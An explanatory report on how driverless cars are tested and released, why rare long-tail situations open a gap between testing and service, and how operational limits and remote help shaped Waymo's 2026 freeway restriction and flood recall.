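# Rare situations in autonomous driving and the gap between testing and service

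## How driverless cars are tested and released

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of a car's driving within set conditions. Companies use them mainly to run robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. The technology grew out of races for robot vehicles that the US Defense Department's research agency held between 2004 and 2007. Google began its own project in 2009. It became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026, Waymo was running driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

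Companies test driverless cars at length before anyone rides in them, but testing covers only a sample of what happens on roads. It is least thorough for the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of the risk. A system may therefore perform better or worse in service than in testing, a difference called the deployment gap.

### What the software does

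An ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and, on most robotaxis, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw readings. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van thirty metres ahead and a cyclist coming up behind it. Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possibilities with a probability for each. For example, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van but may stop. Planning software then compares possible paths for the car and selects one that is legal and leaves enough room. A control program converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Newer systems merge some of these steps into one neural network, a program trained on examples rather than built from hand-written rules, but the network still has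 to do the same work.

An error early in this chain affects the later stages. If the perception software misses a row of traffic cones, the planner will choose a path that is reasonable given its inputs but runs through a road that a work crew has closed. Improvements can also cause problems, because a retrained perception network sends slightly different inputs to unchanged planning software.

### The stages of a release

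Suppose engineers have changed how the car behaves around parked vans. They first test the change in simulation. One common method is log replay, which reruns recorded drives with the changed software to see what the car would have done. Engineers also write scenarios that no car has yet encountered. They then move to a closed course, a private track where staff can repeatedly send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a van without endangering anybody. After that, they test the software on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who can take over. A takeover counts as a disengagement if the technology failed or safety required it.

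The company removes the driver only after that, and usually in steps. It starts with a few cars, often with employees as passengers, then admits the public, and then adds more streets, longer hours and higher speeds. The approved set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours is called the operational design domain (ODD). People elsewhere can still answer queries from the car, an arrangement known as remote assistance.

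The amount of driving differs enormously between stages. In January 2023 Waymo passed one million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. *First Million Rider-Only Miles* compares that total with tens of millions of miles on public roads over the previous decade and tens of billions in simulation. Waymo had therefore simulated more than ten thousand miles for every rider-only mile. Because those totals combine a decade of software versions, they overstate how much driving went into testing any single release.

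A company can also return to an earlier stage of testing. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, restricted Waymo's freeway driving after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them, including those outside California, but continued its service on surface streets. It now tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, Potter reports, and the DMV wants proof that the system reliably handles construction zones and emergency vehicles before driverless cars return to freeways.

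This sequence does not include a federal driving test. States handle licensing and traffic law, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, oversees the vehicle and acts on defects. In September 2026, NHTSA was still drafting an early notice on minimum performance standards for automated driving systems, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes the notice as a request for public comment on how to assess such systems. The company that wrote a software release therefore largely decides whether it is ready, subject to any permits a state requires.

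### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in levels. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged throughout. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its ODD and needs no human ready to take over. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company sells to private owners, is Level 2 despite its name. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

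A crash record for a Level 2 system reflects both the software and the driver's attention, and a good driver may often prevent crashes that poor software would have caused, without the record showing it. That is reason enough to keep Level 2 records separate from those for automated driving systems (ADS), and the reporting rules add other reasons. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that the agency will receive about 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes and about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes each year. Comparing those totals directly could give the misleading impression that driverless cars are much more dangerous.

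Comparing crash counts for automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver-assistance systems would not show that either is safer. About 2,615 of the expected ADS reports concern less serious crashes of a type that Level 2 manufacturers do not have to report. Level 2 systems run on millions of vehicles, most of them privately owned, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Robotaxi fleets record far more data and transmit it immediately. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes filed ADS crashes as Level 2 crashes and vice versa.

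The federal definition of an automated driving system (ADS) includes prototypes, whether or not a safety driver is aboard. The ADS crash record therefore combines crashes from testing with crashes from rider-only service, and anyone measuring the gap between testing and service has to separate them first.

### The operators

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, leads in the United States. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo does not publish figures by city. Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, against 100 in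 Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. By these estimates, about two thirds of the fleet works in three places where it hardly ever snows, so national figures for Waymo largely reflect driving without snow.

Service areas vary as much as fleets do. The same estimates put Phoenix at around 350 square miles and Houston at around 50. These figures go out of date quickly. Within a week in late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

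Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise no longer operates.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal standards assume a human driver, so the company needed an exemption, and in July 2026 NHTSA granted the first one for commercial robotaxis. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), though this limit doesn't show how many are on the road. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that Zoox still needs state authorisation wherever it wants to launch commercial service, and that NHTSA can widen or alter the terms of operation as the technology matures.

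Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. The distinction between levels causes the most confusion with Tesla, because it sells Level 2 software to the public and also files ADS crash reports for its robotaxis. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more such reports in July 2026, including one classed in the filing as a remote-operator collision.

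Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese search company Baidu, carries passengers in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. A Baidu subsidiary in California is on NHTSA's list of companies that must report crashes, but the requirement covers only American roads, so the American records include nothing from the fleet in China.

### The public records

Five kinds of record supply most of what outsiders know about how these cars perform in the United States.

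| Record | Who compels it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | California's DMV, from companies testing under its permits | Switches out of autonomous mode during testing |
| Crash reports | NHTSA, through its Standing General Order | Crashes in which an ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before impact |
| Recall filings | NHTSA, under federal vehicle-safety law | A safety defect and its remedy, often a software update |
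| Crash investigations | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency with subpoena power | The causes of individual crashes, with non-binding recommendations |
| Company safety data | Nobody | Whatever the company decides to publish |

The rules of the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021, changed in the middle of the period that matters most. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report an ADS crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, leads to a tow-away or involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Before the change, they had one day for deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving people outside cars. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting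 Statements*, the agency's own follow-up often came several days later anyway, so the longer deadline may have made little difference to it. The amendment also dropped tow-aways from the Level 2 criteria and ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash.

The new threshold for minor ADS crashes matters more for reading trends. Companies used to report all of them. They now report a minor crash, by the middle of the following month, only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS car was the only vehicle involved, or the ADS car struck something. Most of the crashes no longer reported are light contacts in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, and these make up a large category. Waymo counted 20 contact events in its first million rider-only miles, 18 of them minor, and in more than half of the 20 a human driver had hit a stationary Waymo. ADS reports should therefore fall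 after June 2025 even if the cars have not improved. The change also removes some information, because a car that stops in an awkward place can help cause a collision, as NHTSA recognises.

In May 2026, after considering fourteen public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the crash-reporting order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses. It also declined to collect mileage, saying that the order is an early-warning tool and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The federal data therefore include crashes but not the miles needed to calculate a crash rate, so the mileage has to come from elsewhere, often from the companies. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November round-up of the agency's recent actions, covers tires and vehicle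 lamps but mentions no such proposal. The order is currently set to expire in April 2028.

### Where the deployment gap comes from

A deployment gap measures how well testing predicts performance in service, not how safe a system is. A system could do noticeably worse in service than its testing suggested and still crash less often than human drivers. Testing can mislead for three different reasons.

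Some situations are too rare to have turned up in testing. If a situation arises on average once in ten million miles, a million miles of testing will miss it about nine times out of ten. A service fleet five times the size of the test fleet, driving similar distances per car, will encounter it five times as often, so it soon turns up after release.

Other situations are new, either to the world or to the company. No amount of test driving last year could have included a type of vehicle that went on sale last month. A company that moves from Phoenix to Denver encounters snow, different road layouts and different local habits, all of which are ordinary to the people who live there. Waymo expanded from 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September 2026 to 15 by mid-November, so entering new cities is a regular part of the business.

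The third source is the software itself. A new release may behave differently at a junction that earlier releases handled without trouble thousands of times. Log replay is mainly meant to catch such changes, but there are very many old situations, and a change to how the car handles parked vans can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check. A release that fixes a fault carries the same risk.

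These causes call for different remedies. More test miles slowly reduce the number of situations a car has not met in testing, but they cannot prepare it for something that did not yet exist. Miles driven by an older version count for a newer one only to the extent that the older version's behaviour carried over. Incidents will often involve more than one cause (an unusual lane closure, in a new city, shortly after an update), and telling the causes apart takes detail that the public record may lack. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the three fields of a crash report that an outsider would most need: the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened.

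## What the long tail is and how much driving lies in it

If all of a fleet's driving is sorted into types of situation, a few common types, such as following another car or waiting at a red light, account for nearly all of it. Other types occur once in a million miles, or once in a billion, and there may be a great many of these. The distribution is long-tailed, or heavy-tailed, if the rare types still add up to enough to matter.

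A large sample can contain almost nothing from the tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman compares the problem to a lottery. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would probably include no prize of a million dollars or more, although those are the prizes people dream of winning. Koopman thinks of severe crashes in the same way, because they are very rare per mile but matter more than anything else in the data.

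### Rare, dangerous, difficult and never seen

People in the industry call all sorts of awkward situations "edge cases", and the term blurs together properties that often come apart.

Rarity is how often a situation occurs, and danger is how much harm could result if the car handles it wrongly. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. That is rare, but a car that keeps its distance from pedestrians will probably do no harm. A child running out from between parked cars is both more dangerous and more common. Difficulty is also separate from rarity. City drivers turn left across busy oncoming traffic every day, even though it is hard. A sofa on an empty, well-lit street is unusual but easy to handle, because the car only has to stop or go round it.

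Whether a situation counts as "never seen" depends on the car's data as well as on how common the situation is on the road. If a company's training drives avoid construction zones, its data may contain no high-visibility vests, even though they are common. Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently for this reason. A rare situation can also be in the data, for example if one of the company's cars has filmed a horse on a motorway.

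A company that has only driven in sunshine can collect the missing data by driving in the rain. Oil spilled on a dry road is harder to cover, because a company could sample every road and season fairly and still have no example of it.

The industry standard on the safety of the intended functionality, known as SOTIF, uses two of these distinctions, sorting scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A cyclist swerving round a parked van is known and hazardous, while a parked van on an empty street is known and harmless. The standard is meant to shrink the group of unknown, hazardous scenarios. Nobody can give a current example from this group, because identifying a scenario makes it known. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests sixteen ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios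 there are or how often they occur.

In general engineering, an edge case has one quantity at an extreme, and a corner case has two or more at once. For a car's cameras, very heavy rain would be an edge case, and very heavy rain with a low sun directly ahead would be a corner case. For driving, Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. His example is a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Nothing in the scene is extreme, and the training data includes plenty of people, poles and stop signs.

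Koopman says that any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. This definition is useful against companies that dismiss failures as freak events. But it also makes the statement "edge cases cause most failures" true whatever happens on the road, so evidence that the tail is heavy has to come from counting instead.

### Waymo's count

Waymo has published one such count. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of 4,021 short clips of long-tail driving. The researchers tested their method of finding clips on a recent set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles.

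Software first searched the logs for stretches that met written criteria, using the labels, tracks and map positions that Waymo's systems had already given the objects in them. The criteria fall into eleven categories, including construction, pedestrians, cyclists, debris and special vehicles, and range from cyclists losing control nearby to merging on a freeway. For one category, Waymo used its sister company's AI model, Gemini, to search for particular unusual objects. The searches kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. People then reviewed the results and accepted about 30%, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or about 0.03% of the total.

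This share depends heavily on decisions that Waymo made. If the reviewers had accepted 60% of the stretches, the share would have doubled. They looked only at what the software had kept, so their work shows how often it kept something wrongly but not how much it missed. An object that the labelling software failed to detect could easily escape the search. The share also depends on the roads, since more snow or more freeway driving would bring different events. Who is driving matters too, because the collection mixes clips from manual and autonomous driving, and a hesitant car may provoke other drivers to cut in.

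Measuring the tail by its share of miles also makes it look smaller than it is, because a rare event may last only seconds. Suppose each accepted stretch lasted 20 seconds, the length of the published clips, at an average of 30 miles an hour. The 2,000 accepted miles would then contain about 12,000 events, or roughly one for every 500 miles of all driving. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every two weeks. This is a rough conversion, but it suggests that drivers routinely meet rare events of some kind, even though they seldom meet any particular kind.

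The count doesn't show how much of the risk lies in that 0.03%, or how much of the 0.03% was new to Waymo's cars. Most of the criteria describe situations that engineers had already thought of. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) raises the same objection to methods that use preset tags to judge how well a dataset covers situations on the road, because they can't detect unknown scenarios that the tags don't cover.

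### Why fixing what turns up may not be enough

Koopman's best-known argument is that dealing with the tail by driving, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it may barely help. How much it helps depends on how many types of hazard make up the overall hazard rate, which can't be worked out from the rate alone.

Two hypothetical fleets each meet one hazard per million miles. The few-types fleet's hazards all come from 10 types of situation, while the many-types fleet's come from 10,000 equally rare types. Both fleets drive 100 million miles, and engineers perfectly fix each type the first time a car meets it.

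| | Few-types fleet | Many-types fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average miles between meetings with any one type | 10 million | 10 billion |
| Expected meetings with each type in 100 million miles | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types met at least once | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of the original hazard left | About 0.005% | About 99% |

The last row uses a standard formula in which a fleet that would meet a type *m* times on average has a chance of about e^(−m) of never meeting it, where e is roughly 2.718. That chance is e^(−10), or close to zero, for the few-types fleet and e^(−0.01), or 0.99, for the many-types fleet. After fixing about a hundred problems, the many-types fleet meets a hazard every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

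Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), use larger numbers with the same ratio: a billion miles of testing and either 100 or 100,000 types of surprise. He titled the slide on the shape of the real distribution "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". The question mark matters because the arithmetic shows only what would happen if the tail were that heavy. Real roads presumably have a mixture of common and rare types, so fixes would help a lot at first and then less and less as the common types disappeared.

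The many-types fleet would need about 6.9 billion miles of driving to halve its hazard. The 20,000 cars that Waymo is aiming for would take about seven years to cover that distance at 50,000 miles a year each, and new types would appear in that time. Meeting every type would take far longer. The 2025 study of highway scenarios describes how Hauer and colleagues treated this kind of question as draws from an urn, where each logged scenario is a draw and the aim is to draw every category. By that reasoning, the few-types fleet would be expected to meet every type after about 29 million miles, and the many-types fleet after about 98 billion.

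*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that when the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards to be confident of safety may cost more than any company can afford. Koopman now asks whether companies can catch enough rare cases for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

The example optimistically assumes that every fix works. It also assumes that hazards arrive independently, but *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that they may arrive together because of weather, the date or a public event. An average rate per million miles would not reveal this clustering. For example, a power cut that turns off the traffic lights across a city could confront hundreds of cars with the same unfamiliar situation in one evening, before anyone could write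 a fix.

The assumption that matters most is less visible. In this example, fixing one type does nothing for any other.

### Estimating the share nobody has seen

A company can estimate how much of the tail it has not yet seen with Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good later published. Under this method, the chance that the next event will be of an unseen type is about equal to the share of logged events whose type has appeared exactly once.

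Suppose a fleet has logged 40 unusual events. Fifteen were delivery vans blocking the lane, eleven were construction zones, six were emergency vehicles and four were loose dogs. The other four were a mattress, a horse, a street parade and a fallen tree. Each of these last four types appears only once, so the chance that the next event will be of a new type is about 4/40, or 10%.

The method works because we can take any one event out of the log and check whether the other 39 include its type. They include another delivery van but no other horse, so the horse would have surprised anyone who had seen only the rest. The same is true of four of the 40 events, and there is no particular reason to expect the next one to be different. Dividing one by the estimate, 4/40, gives the average wait for something new, here about ten more events, as *STADS* (2018) explains in applying the method to software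 testing.

The method gives very different estimates for the two fleets after 100 million miles, when each has logged about 100 hazards. The few-types fleet has met each of its ten types about ten times and has almost no one-offs, so its estimate is close to zero. About 99 of the many-types fleet's 100 hazards are one-offs, so its estimate is about 99%. Both estimates match the hazard that actually remains. In principle, a company can therefore use a well-kept log to determine whether its tail is heavy.

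Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, compared the estimate with the true unseen share in a simulated program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, against a true average of 27.7%, and after 50 reports it averaged 8.1% against 7.7%. The method gives slightly high estimates on average because some one-offs are ordinary types that happen to have appeared only once. With 25 reports, however, the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of the simulated samples, so despite the words "upper bound" in the paper's title, an estimate from a single small log could easily be too low.

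The log also has to cover the same kind of driving as the driving being predicted. A log from Phoenix could be used to estimate how often something new turns up in Phoenix, but it would be a poor guide to Denver in January. A log of simulated scenarios would reflect how often engineers chose to simulate each one.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as a type. If the fleet treats each of its eleven construction zones as a separate type because their layouts all differ, the log contains 15 one-offs instead of four, and the estimate rises from 10% to 37.5% even though the driving is the same. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the recordings into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of data in thinly covered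 states rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. Driving logs present the same difficulty, but the 95% figure doesn't apply to cars because the paper's data came from wearables and hospital admissions.

One sensible answer is to treat two events as the same type if a fix for one would also have fixed the other. Koopman's example requires this definition. The number of types then depends on the software as well as the road, and engineers may not know it until they have tried some fixes.

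### The curse of rarity

Koopman's fleet that faces only a few types of rare situation has an easy time because engineers fix each type as soon as a car meets it. That may be unrealistic for software that learns from examples. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that a single rare type would be hard to learn even if there were no others, so the shape of the distribution is not the essential problem.

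Their argument concerns how neural networks train. For each example in a batch, a program calculates how every parameter should change to improve the result. It then adjusts the network by the average of these changes. Suppose one example in a million shows a safety-critical event. In batches of a thousand, about 999 out of every 1,000 batches contain no such event. In the remaining batch, the changes calculated from the one useful example are averaged with those from 999 others, which add random variation but no information about the event.

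Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. They compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every normal example to zero. They assume that the normal examples cancel out on average, and that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. Both averages then point in the right direction, but the variance of the usual average is at least 1/*p* times that of the other, where *p* is the fraction of the data that is critical. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

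They call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros, so that one in a million has a rarity of six, and each extra zero multiplies the variance by ten. The growth is less extreme than "exponential" suggests, but still severe. On the same assumptions, learning about an event that is ten times rarer with the same relative precision takes about a hundred times as much driving with the normal examples included, and about ten times as much without them.

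Leaving out normal examples therefore partly solves the problem, and Waymo's mining does something similar. Keeping 6,888 miles out of 6.4 million makes the events that match the criteria about 900 times as concentrated. Liu and Feng report that common classes in safety-critical perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one, so concentration on this scale could help considerably. But it works only for events that can be defined and found, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is hard. They also note that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer of the events needed to train them.

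The two arguments therefore depend on different assumptions. Koopman's worry would largely disappear if there were only ten types of hazard, but Liu and Feng's would remain, since 100 million miles would still contain only about ten examples of each. If engineers could learn everything from a single example, Liu and Feng's worry would disappear, but the many-types fleet would still have 99% of its hazard.

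### Whether a driver has to have seen it before

Human drivers often meet new situations and mostly cope. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, which can cover only a small part of the long tail. Drivers rely instead on general rules, and one of the most useful is to slow down for anything unclear. They can follow this rule even if they have never come across a mattress, a horse or a disco ball on the road.

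Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin to see from the car. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. Koopman tells the story to show how many strange combinations exist, but it also shows that a driver can handle a combination he has never met, without a specific rule for it, by slowing down when something looks odd.

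If software could do the same, the heavy-tail argument would be much weaker. For a car that reliably slows down, ten thousand types of hazard that all require slowing down are nearly one type. The assumption that a fix helps only with the type that prompted it would then be false, and the fleet facing many types of hazard could improve as quickly as the fleet facing few.

To respond cautiously, a car first has to recognise that something is unclear, and Koopman argues that machine learning tends to be over-confident in these situations. A perception system could confidently mistake a person in a yellow raincoat for a road sign, and a stop sign in a worker's hand may look perfectly clear to it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls for cars that can detect surprises and handle novelty robustly. Slowing down is not always safe or sufficient either, since a cautious car can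 still do the wrong thing by stopping in front of a fire engine.

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how far general rules go. It rebuilt 2,201 construction-zone scenes from dashcam videos and tested several planning programs on them in simulation. The learned planners had trained on ordinary driving, probably with little exposure to construction zones. A planner built from hand-written rules beat all the purely learned ones by at least 20 points, and a hybrid did slightly better still, with 57.5 points out of 100. The rule-based planner crashed in only about 2% of scenes, but it often failed to make the lane changes that the temporary layout required. The simulator gave every planner the exact position of everything, so the experiment couldn't test whether a car would notice that something was unclear.

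A fleet's first encounters with each type of event would provide better evidence. For every event in service, a company could record whether its cars had met that type before and whether they handled it acceptably. If the cars handle most events using general rules, they should do nearly as well on new types as on familiar ones of similar difficulty. If they fail much more often on new types, and the difference persists as the fleet improves, then experience of each type matters and Koopman's arithmetic applies.

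Engineers can also test this by retraining the software on one type of failure and checking whether other types become less common too, as they should if it has learned something general. If only the retrained type becomes less common, the fix is local. Good-Turing estimation would also help if the company applied it to failures instead of all unusual events. If the failure rate held steady and almost every failure was of a type seen only once, the fleet would resemble the many-types fleet. Repeated failures of a few types would instead point to a short list that engineers had not managed to fix.

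Outsiders can rarely run these tests, because companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the narratives needed to sort crashes by type. The entries into construction zones that led California to restrict Waymo's freeway driving show why that detail matters. Construction was already one of the eleven categories in Waymo's mining a year earlier. If all construction zones count as one type, the company had failed to fix a familiar problem, which is closer to Liu and Feng's worry than to Koopman's. But every one of those zones could have been new to the cars if types are defined by layout, and Waymo could check this in its logs.

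## Limits on where the cars drive, and the people who help them remotely

Companies keep driverless cars out of conditions they consider too hard, and they employ remote workers to help when a car meets something its software can't resolve. Both practices reduce the harm from rare situations. They also make it harder to judge the software from its record, because the cars never encounter some rare situations and remote workers help with some of the others.

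### What an ODD contains

J3016, SAE's standard on levels of automation, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions a company designed its system for, which can include particular features of the road and traffic. ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, provides a shared vocabulary for describing these conditions. It groups them into scenery (such as the area, road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (including weather, light and wireless coverage) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed).

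Cruise's first paid driverless service, which began in San Francisco in 2022, had an unusually simple ODD. Its permit allowed the cars to carry passengers on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour, and not in heavy rain, heavy fog or snow. These limits kept the cars away from school traffic, rush hour and nearly all fast traffic.

Waymo's limits in 2026 are broader and change more often. Its San Antonio service opened in February, covering 60 square miles, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Its passenger service no longer uses freeways anywhere. Waymo opened in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Snow is presumably still outside the ODD for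 passenger service there. Some limits combine several conditions, such as Waymo's restriction since April on driving on certain faster roads when the flood risk is high.

### How a car detects the limit

A company can enforce many limits before a car sets off. Its routing software plans routes only on approved streets, and its control centre can withdraw cars or stop taking bookings when forecasters expect a storm.

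The car has to check other limits as it drives. Position and time are easy to check. Rain is harder, but software can estimate it from droplets on the camera lenses, scattered laser pulses and the distance at which the sensors still pick out objects. The hardest conditions to check are those whose danger depends on something the sensors can't measure directly. For example, cameras and lidar may detect water across the road but not how deep it is.

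A car often relies on its perception software to detect that it has left its ODD, but the condition that took it outside may also impair that software. Companies therefore also use indirect signs. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that National Weather Service alerts are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). However, an alert covers a whole area, and a particular street may flood before the alert arrives or stay dry throughout.

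### When stopping is the hazard

A Level 4 car that can't continue has to reach a minimal risk condition without help from a person. J3016 describes this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't go on. Under the standard, a car may stop in its lane, pull off the road or drive itself back to a depot. The choice depends partly on which systems still work, since a car that has lost its steering can only stop roughly where it is.

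"Minimal" means the lowest risk available at the time, which can still be high. A car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road may cause a rear-end crash. On a narrow street, a stopped car can block a fire engine. The crew has no driver to signal to, so they have to contact the company, push past or find another route. Whoever is waiting for the fire engine is most likely to be harmed, but nobody would file a crash report because no vehicles collided.

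Pulling over is sometimes worse than stopping in place. The Cruise car in the October 2023 crash did further harm by trying to pull over after it had stopped. A car therefore has to interpret its surroundings well enough to choose a good place to stop, often just after it has failed to interpret them.

### Why a failure rate applies only to its own ODD

Suppose a fleet drives 1% of its miles in heavy rain, where it has 50 serious failures per million miles, and 99% in better weather, where it has 0.5. Its overall rate is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about one per million miles. If the company suspends service in heavy rain, the rate falls by about half, to 0.5, without any change to the software.

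The passengers and everyone near the cars do benefit from the improvement. But human drivers now make some of those journeys in the rain, so a comparison between the fleet and human drivers is fair only if it also leaves out human driving in heavy rain. The new rate is also no guide to what would happen if the company resumed service in the rain, because it comes entirely from driving in other conditions.

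An operational design domain (ODD) excludes some rare situations, and a failure rate applies only to the ODD in which it was measured. The rate can improve because the software got better or because the company stopped driving in difficult conditions, and it can get worse with no change to the software when the company starts service in a harder city.

A company also needs advance notice to keep its cars away from conditions it has excluded. Snow is usually forecast, and the locations of freeways are known. But a burst water main or a power cut can suddenly put a street outside the ODD while a car is already on it. The software then has to handle a condition it may rarely have encountered, because the company had avoided it.

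### The 2026 flood recall

Two empty Waymo cars were caught in floods in San Antonio in April 2026, Texas Public Radio reported. One became stranded early in the month. On 20 April, the other came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the second car. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable.

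So the car's response failed more than its detection did. The car followed its general rule of slowing for anything unclear, but it should have stopped here. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so outsiders can't tell why the car continued. The planning software may have weighed the danger of stopping on a fast road against an uncertain reading of the water, though that is a guess.

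The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect. One car had gone into the creek, but the defect was in how the system behaved, so it applied to the whole driverless fleet.

Waymo tightened the limits on where and when its cars could drive on the day of the incident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall. It used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which the cars had a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The report calls this a change to the "approved scope of operation", which in practice means a narrower ODD. This interim remedy was meant to keep cars away from such water, and Waymo did not claim that it would make them respond better if they reached it.

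Waymo told NHTSA it was still developing the final remedy. On 11 May the agency acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. No final remedy appears to have become public by late November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a software update that addressed the problem, but the remedy in the filing consists of operating restrictions and new maps.

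### Floods after the interim remedy

The first known test of the restrictions came in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm was unpredicted and that the streets flooded before any flash-flood advisory went out. Because the restrictions depend on warnings, they had not closed those streets to the cars. One car needed recovery, and "a handful" of others, according to the company, got stuck for a time.

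Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was in one of the cars. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own. It got stuck a third time in the right-hand lane under a bridge, while other cars got through shallower water on the left.

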